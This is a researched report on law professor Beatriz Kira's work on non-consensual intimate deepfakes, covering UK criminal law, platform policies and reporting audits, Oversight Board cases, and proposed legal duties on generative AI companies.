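# Beatriz Kira's research on sexual deepfakes made without consent

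## Sexual deepfakes and UK law up to January 2024

Beatriz Kira is an assistant professor of law at the University of Sussex and a research fellow at University College London's Digital Speech Lab. According to ProMarket's profile page *Beatriz Kira*, she trained as a lawyer and social scientist, and her subjects include online safety and content moderation. She argues that the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which gives online services duties about illegal content, does too little about sexual deepfakes made without consent. She thinks platforms should have to do more to stop such images spreading, and that companies supplying generative AI should have a legal duty to stop their tools producing them.

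### Deepfakes and the tools that make them

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has generated or altered with AI and that misrepresents a person or an event. This definition is close to the one in *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in November 2017 opened a forum for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). People later extended the word from these videos to fake speeches and fraudulent video calls.

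Kira's essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, *Deepfakes, the Weaponisation of AI Against Women and Possible Solutions* (2024), is about non-consensual intimate deepfakes (NCIDs). These are sexual or nude images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent. She counts them as a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic.

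Making the first deepfakes took skill and a lot of source material. Their makers used methods such as the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that the fakes improve. One commercial service that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 asked for 250 photographs of the target and took two days. Generative AI removed most of these requirements. Ofcom says that making a deepfake now requires only basic technical literacy, and mentions schoolchildren in the UK, the US and Spain who made fake nudes of one another. Some generative AI products, called nudification tools, are apps or websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found tools that could produce a realistic result from a single photo.

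For Kira, the important change is that perpetrators don't need a real intimate image to make an NCID. To circulate a real one, they first had to get hold of it, perhaps as a former partner or by theft. Now almost anyone with a picture online is a possible target, including people who have never taken an intimate image.

### The harms, and whether it matters that the image is fake

Kira writes that sexual deepfakes made without consent violate the privacy, dignity and sexual expression of the person depicted. They also damage that person's mental and physical health, including through high levels of stress, anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. She identifies wider harms too. These deepfakes risk making sexual activity without consent look normal, and they feed a culture that tolerates making and sharing private sexual images. Deepfakes of women in politics also give other women a reason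 not to stand for office.

The last of these is the hardest to measure. The closest evidence comes from Puglielli and Craanen's employer, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online abuse. Its researchers found that online abuse had left a third of women parliamentarians in Europe feeling less free to speak, and that 21 percent did not want to run again as a result. These figures make Kira's claim plausible, but they cover all kinds of threats and harassment, so they don't measure the effect of deepfakes alone. They also cover only women who already hold seats.

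She also holds that these harms are no different from those of real intimate images, and that the picture's synthetic origin is "irrelevant". If she is right, laws and platforms have no good reason to treat the fake more leniently than the real thing. Her exact wording is slightly more careful (victims suffer "the same or comparable" violations), and she argues the point without comparing victims of fake images with victims of real ones. A footnote in Ofcom's paper contains a good argument for her view. A sexual deepfake of a female candidate can damage her reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy even when viewers know it is fake. If so, the harm doesn't come from deception, and a "made with AI" label would do little for her. Kira accordingly separates NCIDs from political misinformation, for which labels and watermarks are the usual proposals.

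The public does not entirely agree with Kira. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries for researchers, asking them to rate acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). On average, respondents rated posting a real intimate image 0.27 points higher than posting a deepfake, and secretly filming someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them. These are opinions about punishment, mostly from people who had experienced neither kind of abuse, so they are weak evidence about what victims suffer. They do suggest that a lawmaker who adopts Kira's view will need to persuade some of the public.

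Kira's choice of terms reflects the same view. Her own term puts the lack of consent first, and she says that people "mistakenly" call this material "deepfake porn", though she doesn't explain why. In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an opinion on criminal law reform, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) explain that the phrase conveys sexual gratification and consent, so victims struggle to name what has happened to them and the harm looks smaller than it is. Their alternatives include "sexual digital forgery" and "deepfake sexual abuse".

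### Are women the main targets?

Kira says that NCIDs disproportionately target women. She cites a count by Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection technology. They found 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 percent were intimate and non-consensual, and every video they examined on the top five deepfake pornography sites targeted women.

The researchers gathered the data in June and July 2019, so it was almost five years old when Kira cited it and predates the generative tools that worry her. All the sources were on the English-speaking internet. The figure of 100 percent is also based on subjects the researchers identified by taking names from web pages and video titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database that is good at recognising well-known people. Of the subjects they identified, 99 percent worked in entertainment.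 The count could not have included a student, female or male, whose classmate had made a fake of them and sent it to a group chat. It shows only that the public trade in deepfake videos of celebrities in 2019 was in videos of women.

Ajder and colleagues describe an early nudification app that was trained only on images of women and did not work on men. Ofcom says prevalence is difficult to measure, but cites an estimate by the campaign group My Image, My Choice that the most popular deepfake sites had more than 276,000 videos by 2024, the overwhelming majority thought to feature women. That is nearly nineteen times the 2019 total, although the two groups may well have counted differently.

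In the ten-country survey, however, men were more likely than women to say that they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Overall, 2.2 percent of respondents said so. Among men, 1.6 percent reported that someone had made such a video of them, compared with 0.7 percent of women. For threats to share one, the figures were 1.6 and 0.8 percent. For actual sharing, they were 1.5 and 1.0 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

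How can both findings be true? The researchers suggest that some of the men were victims of sexual extortion, where the blackmailer threatens to publish and the video may never appear online for anyone to count. Actresses and singers, meanwhile, are unlikely to turn up in a polling panel. It also matters that a survey reaches only the victims who know. If a man makes a deepfake for his own use, or posts it in a closed forum, the woman in it may never find out, and she will truthfully answer no. The UK was not among the ten countries, and the victimisation figures cover only deepfake videos, which leaves out the still images that nudification tools turn out. The survey is a good reason not to say that only women are victims. It doesn't do much damage to the narrower claim that the sexual deepfakes people publish are overwhelmingly of women, and that claim is enough for most of what Kira goes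 on to argue. (She also suggests that LGBTQ+ people may be especially vulnerable, but infers this from evidence about online hate in general.)

ISD's figures measure demand for the tools. Puglielli and Craanen identified 31 websites offering them, with almost 21 million visits between them in May 2025. A larger ISD study, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), identified 181 sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them at the most popular site. The first study counted visits and the second counted visitors, and the second also included general image editors and face-swapping tools that lacked safeguards against this use, so the figures do not show that demand doubled in a year. They also do not show whether visitors made images, or of whom. ISD also examined requests for deepfakes and online discussion of them, and found that women were disproportionately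 targeted, often to humiliate them publicly.

### The Taylor Swift images

Kira opens her essay with the case that brought sexual deepfakes to general attention. On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on X, formerly Twitter. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, and stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives a figure of over 27 million views in 19 hours, and the Inquirer's *‘Taylor Swift’ searches blocked on X after AI porn outrage* gives 47 million. The reporters probably counted at different times or from different posts. None of the totals includes the copies that other accounts posted once people began to discuss the original.

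Researchers at the detection company Reality Defender found at least a couple of dozen distinct explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift, some of them violent, and some had spread to Facebook, Associated Press reported in *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024). By Monday 29 January X was blocking searches for Swift's name, but searches with the name in quotation marks still worked.

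X already had two policies that banned the images, one on manipulated media and one on non-consensual nudity, so the 17-hour delay was a failure to enforce existing rules. Swift's fans also gave her help that few victims can expect. They flooded the relevant hashtags with ordinary clips of her performing, and some told NBC that their mass reporting got the images taken down.

### The law at the end of January 2024

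Four new criminal offences came into force in England and Wales on 31 January 2024. Section 188 of the Online Safety Act 2023 added them to the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing an intimate image | Intentional sharing, no consent, and no reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | Intentional sharing, no consent, and that intention | 2 years |
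| Sharing for sexual gratification | Intentional sharing, no consent, no reasonable belief in consent, and that purpose | 2 years |
| Threatening to share | A threat, and either the intention that the victim or someone who knows them will fear it, or recklessness about that | 2 years |

The first offence is the significant one. The barristers' chambers 5KBW explains that under the previous law, from 2015, prosecutors had to show that the person who disclosed the image meant to cause distress. Someone who did it for fun or money could deny that intention. Now the lack of consent is enough, unless the sharer reasonably believed there was consent or had a reasonable excuse. Parliament also widened the kind of image covered, from "private sexual" to "intimate". The new term includes images of sexual acts, of someone using the toilet, and of genitals, buttocks or breasts that are exposed or covered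 only by underwear. Some images are exempt, such as those that the person shown had earlier agreed to share publicly.

The offences cover deepfakes because they apply to any picture or video that shows, "or appears to show", another person in an intimate state. It is no defence that the body belongs to someone else or to no real person. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the offences as designed partly with deepfakes in mind. For threats, the prosecution need not even prove that an image exists. For these offences, Parliament had already accepted Kira's position that real and synthetic images deserve the same treatment.

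The law criminalised sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it, as Karlia Lykourgou and Harriet Johnson explain in Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. Parliament did not legislate against making them until 2025. Making an indecent image of a child was already an offence, even if the image was entirely computer-generated. A man who ran a colleague's holiday photo through a nudification tool in February 2024 therefore broke no law on intimate images unless he showed somebody the result or threatened to.

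The platform was not criminally liable either, because under section 188 the provider of an internet service does not count as sharing what its users share. Any duties X or Facebook owed to victims had to come from a different part of the Act, which Kira and Laura Schertel Mendes had described in *A Primer on the UK Online Safety Act* (2023).

That part rests on a duty of care, a concept borrowed from health and safety law. Companies decide how their services work, so they should foresee the harm those decisions may cause and take reasonable steps against it. The duties apply to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people can encounter content posted by other users. Every such service must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and give users a way to report it and to complain. User-to-user services must also remove illegal content swiftly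 once they know about it. For priority offences, which the Act lists for special treatment, services must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the content, rather than wait for a report.

Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a service that follows them counts as complying with the matching duties (a "safe harbour"). Ofcom does not rule on individual posts, so the platform must decide whether a post is illegal, and must act when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post amounts to an offence. Kira and Schertel Mendes point out that this is demanding, since the platform has to consider the poster's state of mind and any possible defence, and they doubt that automated moderation can do it. Intimate images are hard to judge because nothing in the picture shows whether the person in it consented.

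Earlier drafts of the Act would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks of material that was legal but harmful to adults, including misogynistic abuse. The government dropped this category after objections about free speech. The remaining rules were also some way from working when Kira and Schertel Mendes wrote in November 2023. Ofcom's first codes were drafts out for consultation, and it was unclear when they would be fully operational. It was also unclear whether the Act covered AI chatbots that produce content themselves. The government said the Act would cover AI output where it "interacts with user-generated content", but this left open whether it would cover a tool that makes an image for one person and shows it to nobody else.

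## Kira's 2024 argument about platforms and AI firms

Kira made this argument in three places in 2024. She published an academic article, "When non-consensual intimate deepfakes go viral", in volume 54 of *Computer Law & Security Review*. On 23 April she gave a seminar at Sussex under the same title, and Kossowska (2024) published the abstract in *Sussex AI Seminar X Beatriz Kira*. The Verfassungsblog essay, which contains her practical proposals, followed on 3 June.

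The seminar covered measures against NCIDs across what Kira calls the "deepfake stack", the chain of tools and services used to make and spread deepfakes. A developer trains an image model, another company may build an app on it, someone uses the app to make an NCID, and a social media platform shows it to an audience. The Online Safety Act deals mainly with the platform. Kira thinks the Act does too little even about platforms, and that the law should also cover the companies that supply the tools.

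### Platforms' rules and what Kira would change

Kira accepts that changes in criminal law can make it easier to hold individual perpetrators liable, but says criminal liability alone is not enough. A prosecution deals with one person, often months later, and does nothing about the copies that other accounts have posted in the meantime. The platform is much better placed to find those copies.

The Act gives platforms duties concerning their "systems and processes", and Ofcom assesses whether a service has adequate arrangements for dealing with illegal content. At the seminar Kira argued that this approach is insufficient because it relies on platforms' own policies, which are often inconsistent about synthetic media. The duty to remove illegal content applies whatever a platform's policies say, but a moderator who cannot tell whether a post is illegal will probably apply the platform's own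 rules instead, so it matters what those rules cover.

In the essay, she concludes that the content policies of three major platforms are inadequate. Their rules on child sexual abuse material clearly cover artificial images, but their rules on adult content are ambiguous. For example, TikTok's "Safety and Civility" policy prohibited language or behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxxes anyone" (doxxing is publishing someone's private details). A moderator could apply that to an NCID, but the policy did not mention harassment through intimate or AI-generated content. Someone who posted a fake nude of an actress to gain followers could say he was not harassing anybody.

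Kira doesn't show that this ambiguity keeps images online. X's rules already banned the Taylor Swift images and X was still slow to remove them, so clearer wording would not have helped much. Kira treats that case as a failure of enforcement. She also objects that even a platform with clear rules and quick moderators would remove an image only after people had seen it and the victim had been harmed.

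She proposes that platforms adopt an explicit ban on all image-based sexual abuse, covering any unwanted intimate media that depicts a person's likeness, "whether real or synthetic". Every other rule, including those on bullying and harassment, should apply equally to AI-generated material. She doesn't want a separate policy for deepfakes, because moderators would have to work out which images were real before they knew which rule to use. She also suggests priority channels for victims to report images and have them reviewed quickly.

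Kira's model for equal treatment is Meta, which had just announced that it would remove content that broke its rules "regardless of whether it is created by AI or a person". Meta would label AI-generated content that broke no rule. The new approach replaced a separate policy on "Manipulated Media", which critics had called too narrow.

Platforms could make most of these changes without a new law. Kira is less firm with them than with AI companies. She writes that platforms should be "incentivised" to adopt better policies and that regulators should champion better enforcement and redress, but the essay does not set out a new statutory duty for platforms or a penalty for ignoring it.

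### What happens when someone reports an image

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X responded to reports. They used AI to generate nude images of five women who did not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, making 50 posts. They reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through its form for copyright infringement, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

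| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images X removed | 25, all within 25 hours | None in 21 days |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | Not applicable |
| Action against the five posting accounts | Temporary suspension of all five | None |

The difference between the two routes is legal. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, whereas the nudity policy was X's own. Under that policy, X promised to suspend the original poster of such an image immediately and permanently, but it did not even notify the five accounts.

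The audit's design has two weaknesses. The accounts were new and the posts averaged about eight views, so the audit cannot show how X would treat an image that was going viral. The copyright reports also contained more detail, because a short version had failed in a trial run. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a result of 25 to 0.

The audit supports only part of Kira's diagnosis. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me" and did not mention AI, so uncertainty about synthetic images is unlikely to be why X ignored them. X seems to have ignored reports of non-consensual nudity in general. Qiwei and colleagues concluded that victims need enforceable law instead of platforms' goodwill. That fits Kira's wish for more corporate responsibility, but suggests rewriting the policies would achieve little unless someone could compel platforms to follow them.

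Copyright is not a good substitute, because it belongs to whoever took the photo, and the person shown in a deepfake usually did not make it. The researchers also found in trial runs that reporting one copy of an image left other copies up, even on the same account, so a victim would have to find and report each one.

Interviews with real victims are consistent with this. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people about reporting intimate images to platforms and found the processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Thirteen interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, but they cover more than one platform's reporting form.

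The audit only shows how X behaved in 2024. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard comparison by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, is more recent. Between February and May 2026, they read the rules of seven services and went through their reporting screens step by step, as a victim would. The table below gives some of their findings, with Facebook and Instagram combined under Meta.

| Service | Does the rule on intimate images name AI? | Does it ban offers to "nudify" people? | What happens to a reported image during review? |
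| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Snapchat | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Reddit | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| TikTok | It covers "real or edited" images | Not mentioned | Hidden from the person who reported it, visible to others |
| X | No | Not mentioned | Hidden from the person who reported it, visible to others |
| Google Search | No | Not mentioned | Not stated |

Two years after Kira's essay, several companies had adopted the explicit wording she wanted, and others had not. In their text, the researchers list TikTok among the platforms that explicitly include AI-generated images, but they note in their table that its rule doesn't mention AI. X's rule is a good example of the ambiguity Kira described. It dated from 2021 and referred to images that someone took, or appeared to have taken, without consent. Qiwei and colleagues had read the policy as covering sexual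 deepfakes, but Harlan and colleagues classed it as not including AI-generated content, so a victim could hardly be confident about what it covers.

Progress on reporting channels was also mixed. Reddit had made "non-consensual intimate media" a main category in its reporting menu, and X had added a form for reports under the US Take It Down Act, whose 48-hour removal rule took effect in May 2026. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat each offered more than one way to report without explaining whether one led to a faster review. None of the seven services gave a clear timeline for a decision.

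The researchers did not post test images, so they can't say how often reports succeeded. The companies' own figures don't help much, because only X and Reddit published separate numbers for non-consensual intimate images. Reddit received 137,536 such reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 percent, but it is impossible to say whether that is a good rate without knowing how many reports were valid.

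### Meta's two cases at the Oversight Board

Kira's essay discusses two cases that were then before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. In the first case, an Instagram account that posted AI images of Indian women shared a nude picture resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported the picture, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The system then closed the user's appeal as well, and the picture stayed up.

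In the second case, someone posted an AI image of an American public figure, nude and being groped, to a Facebook group. Meta had already removed an identical image and kept its digital fingerprint in a database of known abusive images. Its software matched the new upload to that fingerprint, a technique called hash matching, and took it down. Kira thought the different outcomes raised concerns about how Meta divides its resources between the Global North and the Global South.

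On 25 July 2024, the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) overturned Meta's original decision to leave the Indian image up and upheld its removal of the American one. Meta had already reconsidered and taken the Indian image down after the Board selected the case. It told the Board that it had added the American image to its database because of media reports, and that there had been none about the Indian image. This explanation for the different treatment is more specific than Kira's, but doesn't rule hers out. Relying on media reports also disadvantages private individuals, since journalists are unlikely to report on fake nudes of them.

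The Board also found good evidence for Kira's complaint about unclear rules. Meta banned these images under the phrase "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in its bullying and harassment policy. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get AI-generated sexual images removed from Meta's platforms, told the Board it had never heard of this rule. It had been reporting the images under other policies.

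The Board recommended moving the ban to Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation, changing "derogatory" to "non-consensual", and replacing "photoshop" with a broader term. It also recommended that Meta treat evidence of AI generation or manipulation as a sign that the person depicted had not consented.

This last recommendation points to a difficulty with Kira's principle of equal treatment. Meta's rule on real intimate images applied only if something indicated a lack of consent, such as a vengeful caption, a media report of a leak, or a complaint from the person shown. The "photoshop" rule had no such requirement, because Meta presumed that nobody wanted to appear in a sexualised fake. Applying the rule for real images unchanged to deepfakes would have made some deepfakes harder to remove. Kira's proposed ban covers "unwanted" images, real or synthetic, but she does not explain how a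 moderator should establish that an image is unwanted. The Board considered presuming a lack of consent for all intimate images but rejected the idea, partly because Meta would remove too much legitimate content.

Meta made some of the changes. In May 2024, before the ruling, it had clarified that its nudity policy applied to all "photorealistic" images, and in October 2025 it extended the sexual exploitation policy to AI-generated images. But it kept the words "derogatory" and "photoshop" and did not accept AI generation as a sign of non-consent.

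That refusal was central to a later case. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting her dress with her underwear visible. Meta's software flagged it the next day and two users reported it, but no human reviewed it. One of those users said the video impersonated a friend, who had closed her account. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided the video broke no rule but restricted it to adults. It said it had no indication the woman was "a real person", and that a report from the woman herself would have made the video a violation.

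The Oversight Board overturned that decision in June 2026 in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. It asked Meta to treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign of non-consent and to let users nominate friends or relatives who could report on their behalf. It also noted that Meta's specialised form for reporting intimate deepfakes was available only to residents of Texas and Florida. Kira had called Meta's approach "a promising model", and by this point the company's written rules were close to what she had asked for, but the video had stayed up because of how Meta decided whether the woman had consented.

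### The companies that supply the tools

Rules on large platforms also have little effect on sites that exist to host sexual images. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, within a week of the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other sites. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on those sites to estimate how many deepfake posts and requests there would have been without these events. Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three sites.

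The study cannot separate the effects of the closure from those of the vote, and on one site the rise began before either. It also doesn't measure whether the increase elsewhere fully replaced what MrDeepfakes had hosted. Still, there was no sustained fall on any of the sites, which is a reason to look further up the deepfake stack, as Kira does.

She argues that the law should address NCIDs at the point of creation. In 2024 she thought the definitions in the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, probably excluded generative AI tools. She found no remedy in the new rules on AI either. The EU's AI Act required labels on deepfakes and set minimum standards for foundation models (large models on which others build products), but did not require moderation of what AI tools produced. The UK government's response to its consultation on AI regulation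 treated deepfakes mainly as a threat to trust in information and proposed no specific safeguard against making NCIDs.

Kira found AI companies' own policies much less detailed than those of social media platforms. For example, OpenAI told users not to compromise "the privacy of others" or engage in "any illegal activity", but gave no details of how it enforced these rules. In England at the time, the rule against illegal activity would not have covered someone who made a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent and without sharing it, because that was not yet a crime. The privacy rule might have covered it, but users could not have been sure from the wording.

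Kira therefore wants a legal duty on developers of generative AI and on those who make the tools available to the public. She thinks voluntary commitments would be insufficient. At a minimum, these companies would need rules and enforcement comparable to those of the major social media platforms. They would also have to follow "safety by design", which means building a tool so that it prevents content that breaks its terms. Those terms should prohibit intimate deepfakes. She accepts that technical detection could turn into an arms race, but thinks the harm is serious enough to justify the requirement.

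At one point Kira calls for a ban on creating "all forms of intimate deepfakes", which would include images people make of themselves or with the subject's agreement. Her definition of an NCID depends on the lack of consent, and she does not discuss the difference. There is a practical case for the broader ban, since an image generator cannot reliably check whether the person in an uploaded photo has agreed. But it would prohibit some images that wrong nobody, and a legislator would have to defend that.

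Safety by design also suits some companies better than others. OpenAI can block sexual images of real people and still have a product, but making such images is the purpose of ClothOff, a nudification tool that Kira mentions at the start of her essay. A safety-by-design duty would effectively require a service like that to close, and a regulator would first have to find the people running it.

Kira herself raises the problem of open-source models. Anyone can download, modify and run these models without the developer's knowledge or approval, so it is hard to say who should be responsible for moderating what they produce. She suggests that governments build the expertise to make these models safe, but does not offer a more definite solution.

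Later research suggests that this is a large gap. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) studied how easily people could obtain models for making deepfakes of identifiable individuals. According to Harlan and colleagues, the three researchers identified nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable variants, 96 percent of them aimed at women. Kira's duty on those who make tools available might apply to the websites that host such files, even where nobody can trace the person who made them. It would not cover copies already on people's computers, which will still work after the website deletes the original.

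## How scholars and Parliament took up the work, 2024 to 2025

Nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of Kira's argument about deepfakes. Writers mostly cite her for her definitions and her account of the law, and two works from 2025 use her research to support proposals she did not make.

The first is *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a preprint on English law posted that July. It uses her abbreviation, NCID, and relies on her 2024 journal article for several points. One is her conclusion that the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which governed the sharing of private sexual images before the Online Safety Act, "did not directly apply to fully synthetic content", because it covered only images originally captured with a camera, or parts of such images. The preprint also quotes Kira calling the criminalisation of making NCIDs a "necessary and welcome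 step". The quotation follows an account of the Labour government's January 2025 plan, but Kira wrote it in 2024, so she can't have been commenting on that plan.

The preprint itself proposes strict liability for anyone who makes an NCID without the consent of the person shown. The maker would be guilty whatever their purpose, so a defendant could not escape by calling it a hobby or art. The preprint presents this as the normal standard for sexual offences, which is not quite right. The basic offence of sharing an intimate image also requires no motive, but it spares someone who reasonably believed there was consent, and true strict liability would not. The proposal also leaves out most of what Kira argued for. She thinks prosecuting individuals is not enough, but the preprint's recommendations all concern the individual who makes the image.

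Katharina Mosene's *Unwillingly naked* (2025), an essay for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, is closer to Kira's interest in companies. Mosene suggests forcing payment providers, hosting services and search engines to withdraw their support from deepfake services. She cites Kira's Verfassungsblog essay for the idea, but the essay doesn't contain it. Kira discusses social media platforms and the firms that develop or distribute AI tools. She doesn't mention payments or search, and she comes closest to hosting in a remark about GitHub, where developers share open-source software.

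Mosene's proposal fits Kira's idea of a deepfake stack, because nudification tools need these services too. The precedent is Pornhub, which changed its rules on uploads and age checks after Visa and Mastercard cut ties with it in 2020 over non-consensual content. Nudification services are harder to pressure because, according to Mosene, their customers can also pay in cryptocurrency, but the services would probably still lose casual customers if they couldn't accept cards.

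*Fake Images, Real Harm* (Graham, 2025) starts from similar facts but puts much more weight on criminal law, arguing for new offences in New Zealand. Claire Graham argues that platform rules usually help only after a victim has found and reported the image. The rules also don't reach people who make an image and keep it to themselves, and sites dedicated to deepfakes have no reason to adopt them. Graham would punish the people who make the images, partly to show the public that the conduct is wrong. A legislature could combine this with the proposal from Kira, who also complains that removal comes too late but wants to stop the tools from producing the images.

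### The Bypass Strategy

A paper that Kira co-wrote raises a more serious difficulty for her proposals. In *The Bypass Strategy*, Judson, Kira and Howard (2024) examined Ofcom's draft guidance on illegal content. Ellen Judson is a digital policy specialist, and Jeffrey Howard is a political philosopher at University College London. The *Journal of Media Law* published their paper in July 2024, seven weeks after Kira's essay on deepfakes appeared.

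Their argument starts from the Online Safety Act's test for illegal content, which requires a platform to consider the poster's state of mind and any likely defence. Courts find these questions hard even with lawyers and plenty of time. A man who joked on Twitter in January 2010 about blowing up Robin Hood Airport was convicted and did not win his case until 2012. A moderator has to decide in seconds from a snippet of text, and YouTube alone receives 500 hours of video every minute.

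Ofcom published 390 pages of draft guidance on making these judgements, but said in it that platforms didn't have to make them. A platform would meet its duty to take down illegal content if its own terms prohibited more than the criminal law did and it applied them properly. Ofcom assumed that most services would choose this route, which Judson and colleagues call the Bypass Strategy. The easiest way to write a broader rule is to leave out intent and defences. For example, a platform can remove everything that takes the form of a threat, so that moderators don't have to decide whether it was a joke.

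This leads platforms to remove lawful speech. Criminal courts consider intent and defences because people would otherwise be punished for sarcasm. A platform that removed every post about self-harm would remove posts encouraging it, but also posts by people describing their own experience to help others. Assisting illegal immigration is a priority offence, so a cautious platform might ban all discussion of Channel crossings. Ofcom treated such choices as commercial decisions for the platform. Judson and colleagues reply that the state is responsible for the incentive, because the threat of fines makes broad rules attractive.

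They were predicting behaviour from a draft, and they stress that this may not happen, because the public also presses platforms to leave speech up. They describe the opposite risk too, that a platform could tell Ofcom its existing rules were sufficient and change nothing, since most large platforms already ban some kinds of illegal content.

Judson and colleagues think the alternative to the Bypass Strategy is unworkable, so they do not reject the strategy. They want Ofcom to say how much illegal content it will tolerate, which would make the direct route less frightening, and to publish model terms of service that would satisfy the Act without going beyond it. They also want the largest platforms to explain how they protect free expression when they write broader rules.

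### Does a rule based on consent avoid the problem?

The paper doesn't discuss deepfakes. Its closest example is a platform that bans all sexual content to avoid having to separate legal material from illegal material. Kira doesn't work through an example involving a non-consensual intimate deepfake in either text, but one is easy to construct.

Two accounts might each post a realistic AI-generated nude of a recognisable woman. One image shows an adult performer who sells synthetic images of herself, and her agent posted it. The other shows a nurse, and a former colleague made it with a nudification tool. The first post is lawful and the second is a crime, but a moderator could not tell which is which by looking. The information the moderator needs depends on the platform's rule.

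| The platform removes | What the moderator must establish | Lawful images lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only criminal posts | Whether she consented, whether the poster reasonably believed she did, and whether an exemption or excuse applies | None, if the moderator judges correctly |
| All nudity | Whether the picture shows nudity | The performer's, and every other consensual nude |
| Intimate images that the person shown did not want posted | Whether she wanted it posted | Few, such as those posted in a reasonable but mistaken belief that she had agreed |

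The last of these is Kira's proposed ban on "unwanted intimate media", which is a bypass rule in the paper's sense because it goes further than the criminal law and ignores the poster's state of mind. Her recommendation in June seems mostly consistent with her warning against such rules in July, because the paper objects to rules that catch legitimate speech for the platform's convenience, and a rule based on consent catches very little of it. A reasonable mistake about consent is a good reason not to convict the poster, but hardly a reason to keep the woman's picture online.

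Defences are harder to deal with. A campaigner might repost part of a fake to document abuse, or a satirist might make a realistic picture of a minister in his underwear. A court could consider whether either person had a reasonable excuse, whereas a rule based only on consent would remove both posts. Kira could add exceptions for journalism and satire, but each would bring back some of the legal judgement that a bypass rule is meant to avoid.

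Platforms also can't see consent in a picture, so they will look for a substitute. They could wait for the woman herself to complain, which protects the performer but does nothing for the nurse until she finds out. Or they could treat AI generation as a sign that she did not consent, as the Oversight Board has urged Meta to do. That helps the nurse at once, but the performer may have to prove that she agreed. A platform worried about fines would have good reason to choose the second option and apply it broadly, which is the incentive that Judson and colleagues describe.

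Presuming that sexual deepfakes lack consent seems justified even if it removes some that the subject agreed to, because those are probably rare compared with abusive ones. Applying the same presumption to real photographs would remove a great deal of lawful material, and Kira wants one rule for both. A consent rule therefore establishes what platforms should ban, but they still need to know what counts as evidence. Ofcom could specify this in the model terms of service proposed in the paper.

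### Evidence to Parliament and Ofcom

Kira's evidence to Parliament was mostly about recommender systems, the algorithms that select what appears in a user's feed. In December 2024 she and three Sussex colleagues, Phoebe Li, Julie Weeds and Zoe Asser, submitted written evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating how algorithms and generative AI spread false or harmful content. According to the University of Sussex's *Duty of care and platform regulation*, the submission explained how recommendation algorithms can amplify harmful content and where the law fails to hold them accountable. It also argued for a "break the glass" mechanism for responding to crises.

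Stanley (2025), writing for Kira's own university in *Sussex Law Academic Invited to give Evidence at House of Lords*, says the committee's final report quoted the submission extensively. Stanley does not identify any recommendation that the submission changed. The committee did reach a conclusion consistent with the submission, finding that the Online Safety Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the misleading posts that drove violence in the summer of 2024.

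Kira also leads a British Academy-funded project on how a duty of care for platforms could work in the UK and Brazil. As part of it, she, Asser and Javier Juiz responded in May 2025 to Ofcom's draft guidance on the online safety of women and girls, a subject much closer to NCIDs. They asked Ofcom to clarify the guidance's legal status in relation to its codes of practice, and to give violence against women and girls the same priority as other online harms.

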